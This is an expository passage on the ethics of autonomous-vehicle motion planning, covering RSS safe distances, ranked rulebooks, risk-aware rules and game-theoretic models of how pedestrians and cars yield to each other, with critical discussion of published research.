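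*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation not to drive aggressively, combined with a permission to drive assertively. Without that permission, a car would have to guard against everything other drivers might do and could hardly join a busy road. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a related method that calculates where other road users could go in the next second or two, excluding movements for which they alone would be to blame.

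The central RSS rule gives the smallest safe distance behind another vehicle:

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only b_min. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

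Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, *a* is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

which is about two seconds of driving. If the gap becomes any smaller, the situation counts as dangerous and the rear car has to brake.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to show that cars following the RSS model do not collide along the direction of travel. The proof depends on the parameters. On an icy road where the rear car cannot brake at 4 m/s², 40 metres may be too short. If engineers assume the rear car will always brake at 6 m/s² or more, the required distance falls to 22 metres. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to cars with human drivers, says the rules should permit agile driving because excessive caution would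 block traffic. The people who choose the parameters therefore weigh safety against the flow of traffic before the car treats the resulting distance as binding.

### How a rulebook ranks trajectories

An AV has many duties, including keeping a safe following distance, staying in its lane, obeying the speed limit and making progress, and these rules can conflict. Censi and colleagues introduced rulebooks in 2019 as a general way to state which rule takes priority.

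In Wongpiromsarn's version of the definitions, Ξ is the set of all possible drives, including the movements of other people. A rule is a function *r* that assigns each drive *x* in Ξ a number, zero or higher, for how badly the drive breaks the rule. If r(x) = 0, the drive complies fully. Each rule can have its own measure, such as impact energy for collisions or metres for straying out of the lane.

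A rulebook is a set of rules with a preorder on them. A preorder is a ranking in which every item ranks at least as high as itself, and if A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. One rule may outrank another, have equal rank, or be incomparable to it. Wongpiromsarn gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of incomparable rules. The German Ethics Commission, by contrast, ranked highly developed animals above ordinary property.

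The ranking of rules then produces a ranking of drives:

*x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule *r* with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranking rule *r′* with r′(x) < r′(y).

A drive that does worse than another on one rule can rank at least as high only if it does better on a more important rule. The resulting ranking is also a preorder, so it cannot go in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. It may leave two drives incomparable, in which case the planner needs some other way to choose. If every rule has its own place in a single order, the ranking is lexicographic, so a lower rule counts only between drives that tie on every higher one.

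### A van blocks the lane

A delivery van has stopped in the AV's lane, beside a solid centre line. The rules rank injury first, then crossing the line, then delay. The AV can wait five minutes for the van to leave, or drive round it, crossing the line by 1.2 metres.

| | Injury | Line | Delay | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 m | 300 s | 300 |
| Cross | 0 | 1.2 m | 5 s | 17 |

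In lexicographic order, the AV waits because the two options tie on injury and waiting does better on the line rule, so delay is not compared. The last column uses weights of 1,000 for injury, 10 per metre over the line and 1 per second of delay. Crossing is penalised 12 for the line and 5 for the delay, a lower total than waiting, so the AV crosses.

A higher weight on the line would make the second AV wait too. The weight would have to be about 246 per metre if the van stayed for five minutes, and almost 3,000 if it stayed for an hour. No fixed weight would keep the second AV behind the line however long the van stayed, whereas the lexicographic AV would wait all day to avoid touching the line with one wheel.

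Ranking delay above the line creates the opposite problem, because the AV would then cross the line to save a single second. A better rulebook might put "delay beyond 60 seconds" above the line and shorter delays below it. The AV would then wait for a van about to leave, but drive round one staying for five minutes. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which the best of five trajectories leaves the lane to pass a broken-down vehicle and then returns.

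### When every trajectory carries some risk

The table gives both options an injury score of zero, but every option in real traffic carries some risk of injury. Another driver may hit the AV from behind while it waits, and a motorcycle may come the other way while it crosses. A top rule that allowed no chance of injury would forbid both manoeuvres and almost all other driving. Even stopping would break the rule, because some risk would remain. A text that the Bundestag published for Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving uses the term "minimal-risk condition" for a car that has stopped in the safest place possible with its hazard lights on.

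The AV could instead choose the trajectory with the lowest chance of injury. It could then move, but its other rules would hardly ever matter, because two estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal. If the injury risk were 2 in ten million for waiting and 2.01 in ten million for crossing, the AV would wait no matter how long the delay, and if the risks were reversed, it would cross even a solid line.

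Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks respond by giving each rule an acceptable level of risk. The score of a trajectory τ becomes

r_risk(τ) = max(ρ(r_τ) − γ, 0)

where r_τ is the violation, which varies with what other people do, and γ is the acceptable level. The risk measure ρ reduces the possible violations to one number, such as their average, the worst case, or the average of the worst 1%. If the AV accepts an injury risk of up to one in a million, both options at the van score zero for injury and the lower rules decide.

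Wongpiromsarn works through an example in which an AV driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) approaches people on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.1% chance that one of them will step into the road whatever the AV does. Some others will cross if it slows down, because they will think it is giving way. The rules rank avoiding collisions first, then keeping to the lane, then traffic flow and passenger comfort, which are not ranked against each other. They measure a collision by the square of the impact speed.

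| Trajectory | Chance of collision | Average violation | Worst violation | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | Flow |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | Flow, comfort |
| Move over 1 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lane |

Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely, because more people step out, but reduces the speed of the impact. If a 0.1% chance of collision is acceptable, the AV keeps going. If not, it moves over when the lane rule tolerates a deviation of one metre and brakes to a stop when it doesn't. The AV slows gently if the risk measure is the worst case, the acceptable level is 175 and the lane rule tolerates no deviation, even though this trajectory is the most likely to hit someone. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every reasonable setting. The probabilities are invented, and a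 real limit would have to be much lower, since an AV that took a 0.1% chance each time would hit someone about once in every thousand such encounters.

Acceptable levels also create a new problem, because a minor rule can determine the choice between options with very different risks. Suppose the limit is one injury in a million manoeuvres. One trajectory carries a risk of one in ten million but touches the centre line by a centimetre. Another stays in the lane with a risk of nine in ten million. Both are within the limit, so the AV follows the line rule and takes the second. Over a billion such manoeuvres, that choice would lead to 900 injuries instead of 100. Adding a rule to minimise the remaining risk would not solve this. If it ranked above the line rule, it would again determine the choice in nearly every case, and if it ranked below, the line rule would already have excluded the safer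 trajectory. A small tolerance for touching the line would fix this case, but the same problem would return at the edge of the tolerance.

A later paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), gives an algorithm for finding the best plan under such a rulebook. The algorithm takes the rules in order of priority. If some plans meet the limit for a rule, it discards the others and moves on to the next rule. If none does, it looks for the plans that exceed the limit by the least. It can stop at any time and report how far its answer might be from the best one. Wongpiromsarn tested it on a simulated motorway merge, where avoiding a collision outranks keeping a three-second gap.

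### Ranked rules in a working planner

Exact lexicographic planning usually requires a separate calculation for each level of the ranking, which can take too long in a moving car. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, approximated the ranking with a single calculation in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. Their planner sorts nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency) and penalises violations in the higher tiers much more heavily.

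In 150 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic, the planner replanned ten times a second. With a time limit, the median calculation took 28 milliseconds and the longest took 104. Without the limit, the longest took 5.74 seconds. On 16 safety and traffic rules, the planner's average compliance was only 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers, although its compliance with speed limits was 2.3 points lower. The simulator gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings, which a real car would not have. Twelve of the 25 rules in the full evaluation, including those on stop signs and giving way at pedestrian crossings, had no dedicated term in the planner.

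The planner also logs how far it relaxes each rule, so an engineer can look up which rules it relaxed and when. It relaxed its collision-avoidance margin in 2.5% of steps and the speed limit in 1.6%. However, the log does not show that the planner respected the ranking. The planner adds all the penalties together, so a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh a small loss of safety.

The same group examined this weakness in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026). Their first planner squared each violation, which made small violations count for almost nothing. A centimetre over the line, or 0.01 metres, counted as 0.0001. They proved that, with squared penalties, no finite weights reproduce the ranking exactly if keeping a higher rule increases the penalty under lower ones. With unsquared penalties, suitable weights can exist, but they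 are often not the ones engineers expect. In nine of the eleven types of scenario for which the group could calculate weights, the tiers needed nearly equal weights instead of the usual 100, 10 and 1. Weights that worked at one moment also typically failed at the next. At the blocked lane, for example, the weight on the line would have to rise as the wait grew longer. The group recommends using the fast calculation with a monitor that switches to the exact method when the weights fail, though its own monitor detected only some of the failures.

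Halder and colleagues avoid weights by rounding each violation and combining the results into one number, with the most important rule first. They use binary digits, but the idea also works in decimals. If waiting behind the van scored 0 for injury, 0 for the line and 9 for delay, its number would be 009. Crossing might be 010, which is higher, so the car would wait. Rounding also makes nearly equal options tie on the higher rules, so the choice between them depends on the lower ones.

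### How well the rankings match human judgement

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) compared a rulebook with human preferences. They formalised 19 rules. Because these can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, they sorted them into seven groups for people to rank instead. Collisions and other safety-critical matters came first, followed by rules about the road, such as staying on the correct side. They then used a data set in which people had compared pairs of trajectories in 92 traffic scenes.

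The rulebook matched the majority preference for 80.9% of the pairs, although Chang and colleagues had not fitted it to the data. Individual participants agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. Using a separate ranking for each scene raised agreement to 86%, but Chang and colleagues chose those rankings using the same preferences they tested them against. In one scene where pedestrians came close to the car, the standard ranking favoured swerving to give them more room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem. A rulebook that measured only distance would not account for responsibility, which is central to RSS.

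Chang and colleagues also tested two simple driving agents, a conventional planner and a learned policy, in 227 kinds of scene. Software varied the details of each scene to find difficult cases. Depending on the type of scene, the conventional planner broke at least one rule in 77 to 99% of the trials and the learned policy in 93 to 98%. Because the software looked for difficult cases and breaking even a minor rule counted as a failure, these are not ordinary failure rates. The agents differed more clearly on a score that gave more weight to higher-ranking rules, where 1 means breaking every rule. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, the conventional planner averaged 0.47 and the learned policy 0.25.

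### Who justifies the ranking

A rulebook does not explain the order of its rules. A passenger stuck behind a van for five minutes may reasonably ask why staying behind a solid line matters more than avoiding the delay. If the reason is that crossing solid lines causes crashes, a utilitarian will point out that the real standard is expected harm and the ranking is only a convenient way to apply it.

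The utilitarian seems right about the lower rules. People may owe some obedience to traffic law as such, but few drivers treat a centre line as absolute, and it is hard to see whose rights an AV violates by crossing one on an empty road. But the ban on sacrificing uninvolved people applies even when breaking it would save lives, so its defenders need an argument like the one from respect for persons. A single rulebook can therefore contain rules with quite different justifications.

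The right ranking of rules also depends on the circumstances. Chang and colleagues suggest that an ambulance on duty might rank progress above staying on the correct side of the road, and that a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance. Somebody then has to justify both the rankings and the choice of which one to use in each situation.

Defenders of rulebooks can reply that a ranking is at least open to inspection. Gerdes and Thornton hoped that stating priorities explicitly would let programmers, regulators and road users discuss them. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, as if its passengers' comfort mattered more than staying on the correct side of the road. A regulator who saw that priority in a rulebook could reject it before any car acted on it, but might not discover it in a learned policy until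 a car swerved.

A manufacturer could publish the weights in a cost function too, so the advantage over that approach is smaller. It is easier to object to "comfort before the correct side of the road" than to a weight of 10 per metre. But a ranking also depends on numbers and definitions. At the blocked lane, an AV that tolerates 60 seconds of delay behaves differently from one that tolerates 600, even with the rules in the same order. When Chang and colleagues judged whether a car was on the correct side by its centre instead of its whole outline, the rulebook's preference changed for 69 pairs of trajectories. Halder and colleagues also cite user studies that cast doubt on whether people can interpret rules written in formal logic.

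The Ethics Commission asked that guidance on programming be as transparent as possible and that an independent body review it. The reviewers would need to know the rules' order, measures and acceptable levels, and to see how the car behaved in test cases. They would also need moral arguments of their own, because a rulebook could be transparent and still rank passengers' comfort above pedestrians' lives.

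## Road users as players in a game

Cost functions and rulebooks usually treat other people's behaviour as something to forecast. But pedestrians also predict what a car will do, based on how cars of that kind normally behave. In Wongpiromsarn's example, some people stepped out because they thought a slowing car was giving way.

Suppose an AV drives along a shopping street where twenty people are waiting to cross between the official crossings. If they expect cars to keep going, perhaps two of them step out, and each stop delays the AV by ten seconds. Stopping is plainly right both times, because a ten-second delay matters far less than an injury. But once people learn that the car always stops, all twenty may step out, delaying the AV by 200 seconds instead of 20. Eighteen more people also get across without waiting. Neither effect is visible in a single encounter, so judging the AV's policy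 means considering how people will respond to it over time. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work out that response.

### The crossing game

A pedestrian stands at the kerb as a car approaches, and each can go or stop. The table below gives their payoffs, with the pedestrian's first. Going first is worth 1, stopping is worth 0, and a collision is worth −10 to each player.

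| | Car goes | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If the car goes, the pedestrian does best to wait, and if the pedestrian waits, the car does best to go, so that pair of choices is an equilibrium. The reverse, in which the pedestrian goes and the car stops, is also an equilibrium. Game theorists call this kind of game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each player prefers that the other yield, and both do worst if neither does.

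In another equilibrium, both players act at random, each going one time in eleven. At that rate neither can gain by changing, because one chance in eleven of losing 10 cancels ten chances in eleven of gaining 1. The two collide in one encounter out of 121, and each has an average payoff of zero, the same as if both always stopped. A traffic light that gave each of them priority half the time would raise each player's average payoff to one half.

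### A car that always yields

Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) uses the game of chicken to predict how pedestrians would treat AVs. On most streets today, pedestrians give way even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose in a collision than the driver, and the driver may be drunk or distracted. With the payoffs in the table, a pedestrian should step out only if the chance that the driver will not stop is below one in eleven. If the pedestrian's payoff from a collision were −1,000,000 instead of −10, that chance would have to be below about one in a million.

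An AV that always stops effectively removes the "car goes" column. The pedestrian then gets 1 by going and 0 by waiting, so the pedestrian always goes, and the equilibrium in which the pedestrian waits disappears. This holds only where the car has room to brake, so the policy does not protect someone who runs out from behind a parked van.

In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball says the trip would be like driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children" for the passenger. AVs might also exploit one another by cutting in, since the car behind is sure to brake. Cities could respond by fencing off pavements, removing crossings and punishing jaywalkers. Or they could reserve central streets for pedestrians and have cars drop their passengers at the edge. Millard-Ball's model predicts that pedestrians will gain power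 over cars, but it cannot show whether that would be bad. It also assumes that people will use this power whenever it saves them time, which only observation on real streets can confirm.

Millard-Ball remarks that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than swerve. A manufacturer could do this by programming its cars never to stop for pedestrians and publicizing the fact. Pedestrians who understood would wait, so the cars would not be delayed. The payoff table does not rule this strategy out, even though it would kill any child who stepped into the road without understanding the danger.

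### Sequential chicken

Real encounters last several seconds, and each side can slow a little and see what the other does. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models this as a game called sequential chicken. A pedestrian and an AV approach the same square of a grid from different directions. On each turn, both simultaneously choose whether to move one square or two. They cannot steer, signal or stop completely, so each learns the other's intentions only from the other's position. The model assigns a small penalty to each turn of delay and a much larger one to a collision.

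Fox and colleagues solve the game backwards from the crossing. The value of a position is the payoff a player can expect from there if both play as well as possible. Each turn then becomes a payoff table like the one above, with the values of the positions the players could reach next as its payoffs.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the two collide if they reach the crossing on the same turn and that delay carries no penalty. If both move fast from two squares away, they collide on that turn. If both move slowly, each is then one square away, and they collide on the next turn. They avoid a collision only if one moves fast and the other slowly. Since they are in identical positions and cannot signal, neither can do better than toss a coin, so they collide half the time.

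From three squares away, moving fast is riskier because a collision is certain if both do it, whereas if both move slowly they reach two squares, where the chance of a collision is even. In equilibrium each moves fast one time in three, and they collide one time in three. The same method gives a collision chance of one in five from four squares, one in eight from five squares and one in 89 from ten.

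Starting further away lowers the risk of a collision because each turn gives the players another chance to choose differently, but the risk never falls to zero. Once a collision is so unlikely that its expected loss is smaller than the loss from a turn's delay, neither player has a reason to slow down yet. Fox and colleagues' full model has the same feature, so its best strategies always leave a small chance of a collision.

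Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, explain why the players have to be partly unpredictable. If one player always yielded, the other could always go. An AV that occasionally keeps going gives pedestrians a reason to yield. Two road users who keep trying to let each other through get closer to a collision without settling who goes first, so politeness doesn't solve the problem either.

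Better signals solve only one of the model's two problems. If both players are willing to yield but do not know who should, a flash of the headlights or a painted give-way line can settle the matter. Fox and colleagues suggest adding other signals for this reason. But if pedestrians know that the car will stop whatever it signals, they can ignore the headlights. The car then needs some way to make stepping out unattractive to them.

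### Penalties short of a collision

In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) call deliberately provoking an occasional crash "undesirable and unethical". They add that a death caused by such a program might count as premeditated, and therefore as murder instead of manslaughter. They propose replacing rare collisions with smaller but more frequent penalties, such as a horn blast or a jet of water.

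If the car always stops but penalises anyone who forces it to, the penalty deters people in the crossing game only if it exceeds 1, the value of going first. A horn that people soon learn to ignore would not be enough.

Camara and Fox favour having the car drive close enough to make an assertive pedestrian uncomfortable. They divide the space in front of the pedestrian into three zones. In the nearest zone the car can no longer brake in time, and in the furthest the pedestrian can still get out of the way without relying on the car. In between, the pedestrian's safety depends on the driver or software choosing to brake. The inner and outer edges of this middle zone are at

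d_crash = v·t_c + v² / (2μg)

d_escape = v·t_p + w·v / v_p

where v is the car's speed, w its width, t_c and t_p the reaction times of the car and the pedestrian, v_p the pedestrian's speed, μ the grip of the tyres and g gravity. Take a car 1.8 metres wide travelling at 5 m/s (18 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and a grip of 0.7. If the pedestrian reacts in one second and walks at 1.4 m/s, the middle zone runs from 4.3 to 11.4 metres. For someone who walks half as fast, it extends to almost 18 metres. A manoeuvre meant to hurry a confident adult would therefore leave a frail person dependent on the car's brakes for longer.

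Such a tactic would injure nobody if it worked as intended, but it would still use fear to make people give way. Camara and Fox find almost no precedent for engineers designing civilian systems to deliberately harm the public, and they regard the legal status of even small penalties as unclear. In their review of driverless cars, the Law Commissions of England and Scotland asked the milder question of whether AVs should ever "edge through" pedestrians. According to Highways Magazine's *Driverless car consultation sparks debate*, this was among the issues that provoked heated disagreement.

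### When pedestrians cannot tell the cars apart

In Millard-Ball's model, pedestrians know that every AV will stop. In *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, Yoo and Slavkovik ask what happens if only some will. In their game, a pedestrian crosses the road illegally in front of an AV. Some AVs give priority to people outside the car and others to their occupants. The pedestrian knows the proportion of each type but not which type is coming. A game with this sort of uncertainty is called Bayesian.

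The table combines the pedestrian's payoffs from the crossing game with values that Yoo and Slavkovik use for the cars. Both kinds of car lose 0.1 in a collision. The outsider-protecting car loses nothing by stopping, but the occupant-protecting car loses 0.2, so it does better by hitting the pedestrian than by stopping. The table also assigns a value of 1 to going unobstructed.

| | Outsider-protecting car goes | Outsider-protecting car stops | Occupant-protecting car goes | Occupant-protecting car stops |
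|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −10, −0.1 | 1, 0 | −10, −0.1 | 1, −0.2 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, −0.2 |

The occupant-protecting car gets a higher payoff from going than from stopping, whatever the pedestrian does, so it always goes. The outsider-protecting car goes if the pedestrian waits and stops if the pedestrian goes.

Let *p* be the share of outsider-protecting cars, *a* the pedestrian's payoff from a collision, *c* the payoff from going while the car stops, and *e* the payoff from waiting. A pedestrian who goes gets *c* from a share *p* of the cars and *a* from the rest. Going is therefore at least as good as waiting if

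p·c + (1 − p)·a ≥ e

which rearranges to

p ≥ (e − a) / (c − a)

With *a* = −10, *c* = 1 and *e* = 0, the threshold share of outsider-protecting cars is 10/11, or about 91%. Below it, the only equilibrium is for pedestrians to wait and both kinds of car to go. At or above it, that equilibrium still exists, but there is another in which pedestrians go, outsider-protecting cars stop and occupant-protecting cars keep going.

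Yoo and Slavkovik suggest that policymakers keep the share of outsider-protecting cars just below 100%, so that the few occupant-protecting cars discourage pedestrians from stepping out. Their model gives this advice little support. In the equilibrium where pedestrians go, the occupant-protecting cars hit people without discouraging anyone. If 95% of cars protect outsiders, going has a higher average payoff (0.45) than waiting, but one crossing in twenty ends in a collision.

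The threat is sure to work only when the share is below the threshold, and then pedestrians wait for every car, including those that would have stopped. If collisions are serious, very few dangerous cars are enough to cause this. If a collision gave the pedestrian a payoff of −1,000, one occupant-protecting car in a hundred would make every pedestrian wait. This is close to Millard-Ball's description of the present, except that dangerous AVs replace drunk and distracted drivers.

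### A car that does not stop

The occupant-protecting car keeps going even in the equilibrium where pedestrians step out. Yoo and Slavkovik say that this applies only to dilemmas in which a collision is unavoidable, and that in normal traffic the car would yield at lights and marked crossings. But in their game the car can avoid a collision by stopping, so its choice is between delay and hitting someone.

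In the table, if the pedestrian goes, the two players' payoffs total −10.1 when the car also goes and 0.8 when it stops. A utilitarian could defend going only if the threat prevented enough delay or harm elsewhere to offset the difference. It prevents none in the equilibrium where pedestrians step out anyway. In the equilibrium where they wait, the threat saves the cars time, but only with pedestrians who understand it. The statistical behaviour of a fleet does not warn a toddler or someone distracted by a phone.

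Someone who accepts duties can object more directly. Gerdes and Thornton's first law forbids a car to hit a pedestrian it could avoid, and under the argument from respect, it may not sacrifice one pedestrian to keep others on the kerb. Crossing illegally may affect who pays for the damage, but few people think jaywalkers deserve death or serious injury.

Yoo and Slavkovik use the example of a carjacking to motivate the occupant-protecting car. If an armed robber blocks the road, stopping may seriously endanger the passengers, and most people would accept some right to drive away. This justifies an exception when the car has good evidence of an attack, but not driving at everyone who crosses illegally, most of whom are just in a hurry.

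A manufacturer might instead bluff, announcing that its cars will not stop but programming them to do so. If the bluff worked, it would discourage jaywalkers without anyone being hit. But the manufacturer would have to lie about safety, whereas Yoo and Slavkovik hope that manufacturers will advertise their cars' ethical principles openly. The bluff would also be hard to keep up, because the first videos of cars stopping would reveal how the whole fleet was programmed.

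A more defensible car would keep its speed while the pedestrian waits but always brake if someone steps out, as Yoo and Slavkovik's outsider-protecting car does. Even if every AV behaves this way, there can still be an equilibrium in which pedestrians wait, since nobody gains by stepping in front of a car they expect to keep going. This equilibrium becomes fragile when a pedestrian can step out early, in full view, and leave the car to respond.

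### How planners use games

In a leader–follower, or Stackelberg, game, one player moves first and the other responds. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an earlier model by Bjørnskau in which a cyclist reaches a zebra crossing and moves before the driver. In the only stable outcome, the cyclist rides across and the driver yields. A pedestrian who steps out early has the same advantage of moving first.

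An AV can also act first and let other drivers respond. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) surveys game-theoretic methods for motorways, slip roads, roundabouts and junctions without signals. On a slip road that is about to end, a leader–follower planner works out the other driver's best response to each move the AV could make. If the AV signals and starts to move across while there is plenty of room, the driver behind can brake gently or risk a crash, so the planner predicts gentle braking and the AV merges. If the planner instead treated the other car's speed as fixed, the AV might wait until the slip road ran out.

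A game-theoretic prediction of what another driver will do can be wrong if that driver is looking at a phone. Bayesian planners allow for this by assigning probabilities to different kinds of driver. Other planners use level-k models, which limit how far people reason about one another. A level-0 driver ignores everyone else's reasoning, a level-1 driver responds to level-0 drivers, and so on. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that an AV cannot observe what other road users intend and has to infer it from their movements and the setting.

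Iterated best response finds a choice for each road user without requiring anyone to lead. The planner starts by guessing what everyone will do, finds the AV's best response, then finds each other driver's best response to that, and repeats. If the choices stop changing, they form a Nash equilibrium. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines this method with a neural network that predicts traffic. Its planner considers up to 128 four-second trajectories for the AV and five for each surrounding vehicle. In each of ten rounds, it shifts weight towards trajectories that make progress and ride comfortably, and away from those likely to lead to a collision or pass too close to another vehicle. If other drivers do not behave as the game predicts, the planner makes smaller adjustments and relies more on the network's original forecast.

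Distelzweig and colleagues compared the planner with one that uses the same set of trajectories but assumes that other vehicles will hold their speed whatever the AV does. In the simulations, the other vehicles followed a learned model of human driving. Reasoning about their reactions helped in 30 lane changes in light to dense traffic, where the AV needed cooperation and the game-theoretic planner scored 70.03 out of 100, compared with 63.40. Such reasoning was of little use in two sets of mostly routine scenarios, where the game-theoretic planner scored slightly lower, with 87.36 against 88.53 on one and 86.50 against 89.50 on the other.

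In another test, the planner chose very cautious trajectories before the first round, with a progress score of 46.97 and a no-collision score of 99.29. After one round, progress rose to 86.69 and the no-collision score fell to 98.04. After ten rounds, the scores were 87.10 and 98.93. Most people would probably want the AV to make more progress than it did at the start, but the method cannot show how much additional risk that progress justifies. That depends on the rewards and penalties the designers chose.

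### Weighing other people's payoffs

In the simplest games, players care only about their own payoffs. Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, measures how much someone also cares about another person's. Researchers often express it as an angle φ:

U = cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × other's payoff

At 0 degrees the player is purely selfish, at 45 degrees both payoffs count equally, and at 90 degrees only the other person's counts.

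Suppose that merging now would save an AV two seconds and delay the driver behind by three. A selfish AV would merge, while one that gives equal weight to its own time and the other driver's would wait. The AV's choice switches from merging to waiting at a social value orientation of about 34 degrees, where the other driver's time counts for two-thirds as much as its own.

In Yoo and Slavkovik's game, a much smaller angle is enough to make the car stop. Let *w* be the weight on the pedestrian's payoff relative to the car's own. When the pedestrian goes, the occupant-protecting car gets −0.1 − 10*w* by going and −0.2 + *w* by stopping. It stops if *w* is greater than 0.1/11, or about 0.009, which corresponds to an angle of half a degree. The car keeps going only if the pedestrian's interests count for less than a hundredth as much as its own. Such a car is better described as ignoring people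 outside it than as giving priority to those inside.

A planner can use the angle in two ways. The first is to predict how other drivers will behave. Someone who has just let two cars in will probably let in a third, and Distelzweig and colleagues mention planners that adapt to defensive or aggressive driving styles. The second is to set how selfishly the AV itself should drive, which is a moral choice that data about people's selfishness cannot settle.

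Combining the two uses can have unfair results. An AV might yield to drivers it predicts will be aggressive and push in front of those it predicts will be considerate. This avoids conflict in each encounter, but over many encounters it rewards aggressive driving and gives considerate drivers a reason to change their behaviour. A designer would have to consider that effect too, even though each decision to yield was sensible.

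### Where the payoffs come from

Critics of game theory as an approach to ethics can point out that it takes payoffs as given. The equilibrium follows from numbers that someone has to choose. Michieli and Badia's game is an unusually clear example. A cyclist at a zebra crossing can wait, dismount and walk, or ride across, and the rules give priority only to people on foot. The AV always stops, so the cyclist rides across, for a payoff of 20 rather than the 3 for waiting while the AV also stops.

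Michieli and Badia then suppose that the law gives cars priority and fines anyone who crosses in front of them. In the new equilibrium, the cyclist waits and the AV goes, which they take as evidence that the new rules work. The fine of 15 reduces the payoff from riding to 5, which is still more than the original 3 for waiting. If the car stops, waiting becomes the better choice only because Michieli and Badia also raise its payoff to 15, on the grounds that waiting is now the right thing to do under the law. They thus assume that cyclists care a good deal about obeying the new law, which is much of what the model was supposed to show.

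They also rate it as worse for an AV to hit someone than for a human driver to, because society is less willing to accept a machine's error. That may be true of public opinion, but it is a controversial basis for deciding how heavily to weigh an injury.

Researchers can try to measure payoffs instead of assuming them. Camara and colleagues had sixteen people play sequential chicken as a board game. The players cared more about saving time than about avoiding collisions, especially when the winner received two chocolates and the loser one. The group later used laser sensors to track pairs of people walking towards each other, and inferred that the walkers treated a collision as about as bad as losing three seconds. When a simulated car approached them in virtual reality, people behaved as if almost no time saved could justify a collision.

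Camara and Fox attribute the low figure to the safety and competitive feel of the laboratory, and the virtual-reality result is clearly more useful for predicting pedestrians. But even a perfect measurement of the risks people are willing to take for themselves would not determine what risks an AV may take on their behalf, or how much a passenger's time should count against a pedestrian's safety.

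An equilibrium can also reflect unequal power. In Camara and Fox's model, the player who would suffer more in a collision yields more often. They suggest that buying a heavy SUV can be rational for people who value their time highly, because others will get out of the way. If everyone reasons like this, they end up in an arms race in vehicle size, which Camara and Fox propose to discourage with taxes or other penalties. The analysis explains why pedestrians give way to large cars, but being easier to injure is hardly a reason that they should.

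### Choosing among equilibria

Even with agreed payoffs, the crossing game has an equilibrium that favours the car, another that favours the pedestrian and a third that is bad for both. Economists can often predict which equilibrium players will choose from their past behaviour, but an AV may meet a pedestrian only once and has a few seconds to decide. Fox and colleagues therefore propose a method that both players could use to select the same equilibrium without shared history.

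The choice of equilibrium can reverse what the theory recommends. Suppose the pedestrian in the crossing game becomes more vulnerable, so that their payoff from a collision is −100 instead of −10. In the equilibrium where both act at random, the car now goes only one time in 101, because a smaller risk is enough to balance the pedestrian's gain from going first. The pedestrian goes as often as before. Greater vulnerability therefore makes the car yield more, whereas in Camara and Fox's model it makes the pedestrian yield more. An engineer who simply programmed an AV to play "the game-theoretic solution" would unknowingly decide which of them yields more.

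Yoo and Slavkovik regard the two equilibria above their threshold as possible social norms, and expect local habits, culture and road layout to determine which one people follow. That is a reasonable account of how a norm arises, but it leaves open whether the norm is good. A utilitarian would compare the total delay and risk under each. Letting a car with four people in it go before a single waiting pedestrian, for example, may save more time overall. Someone concerned with fairness might prefer that cars and pedestrians take turns, as they do at a signal, or that priority go to whoever would otherwise wait longest. The payoff table is compatible with all of these views.

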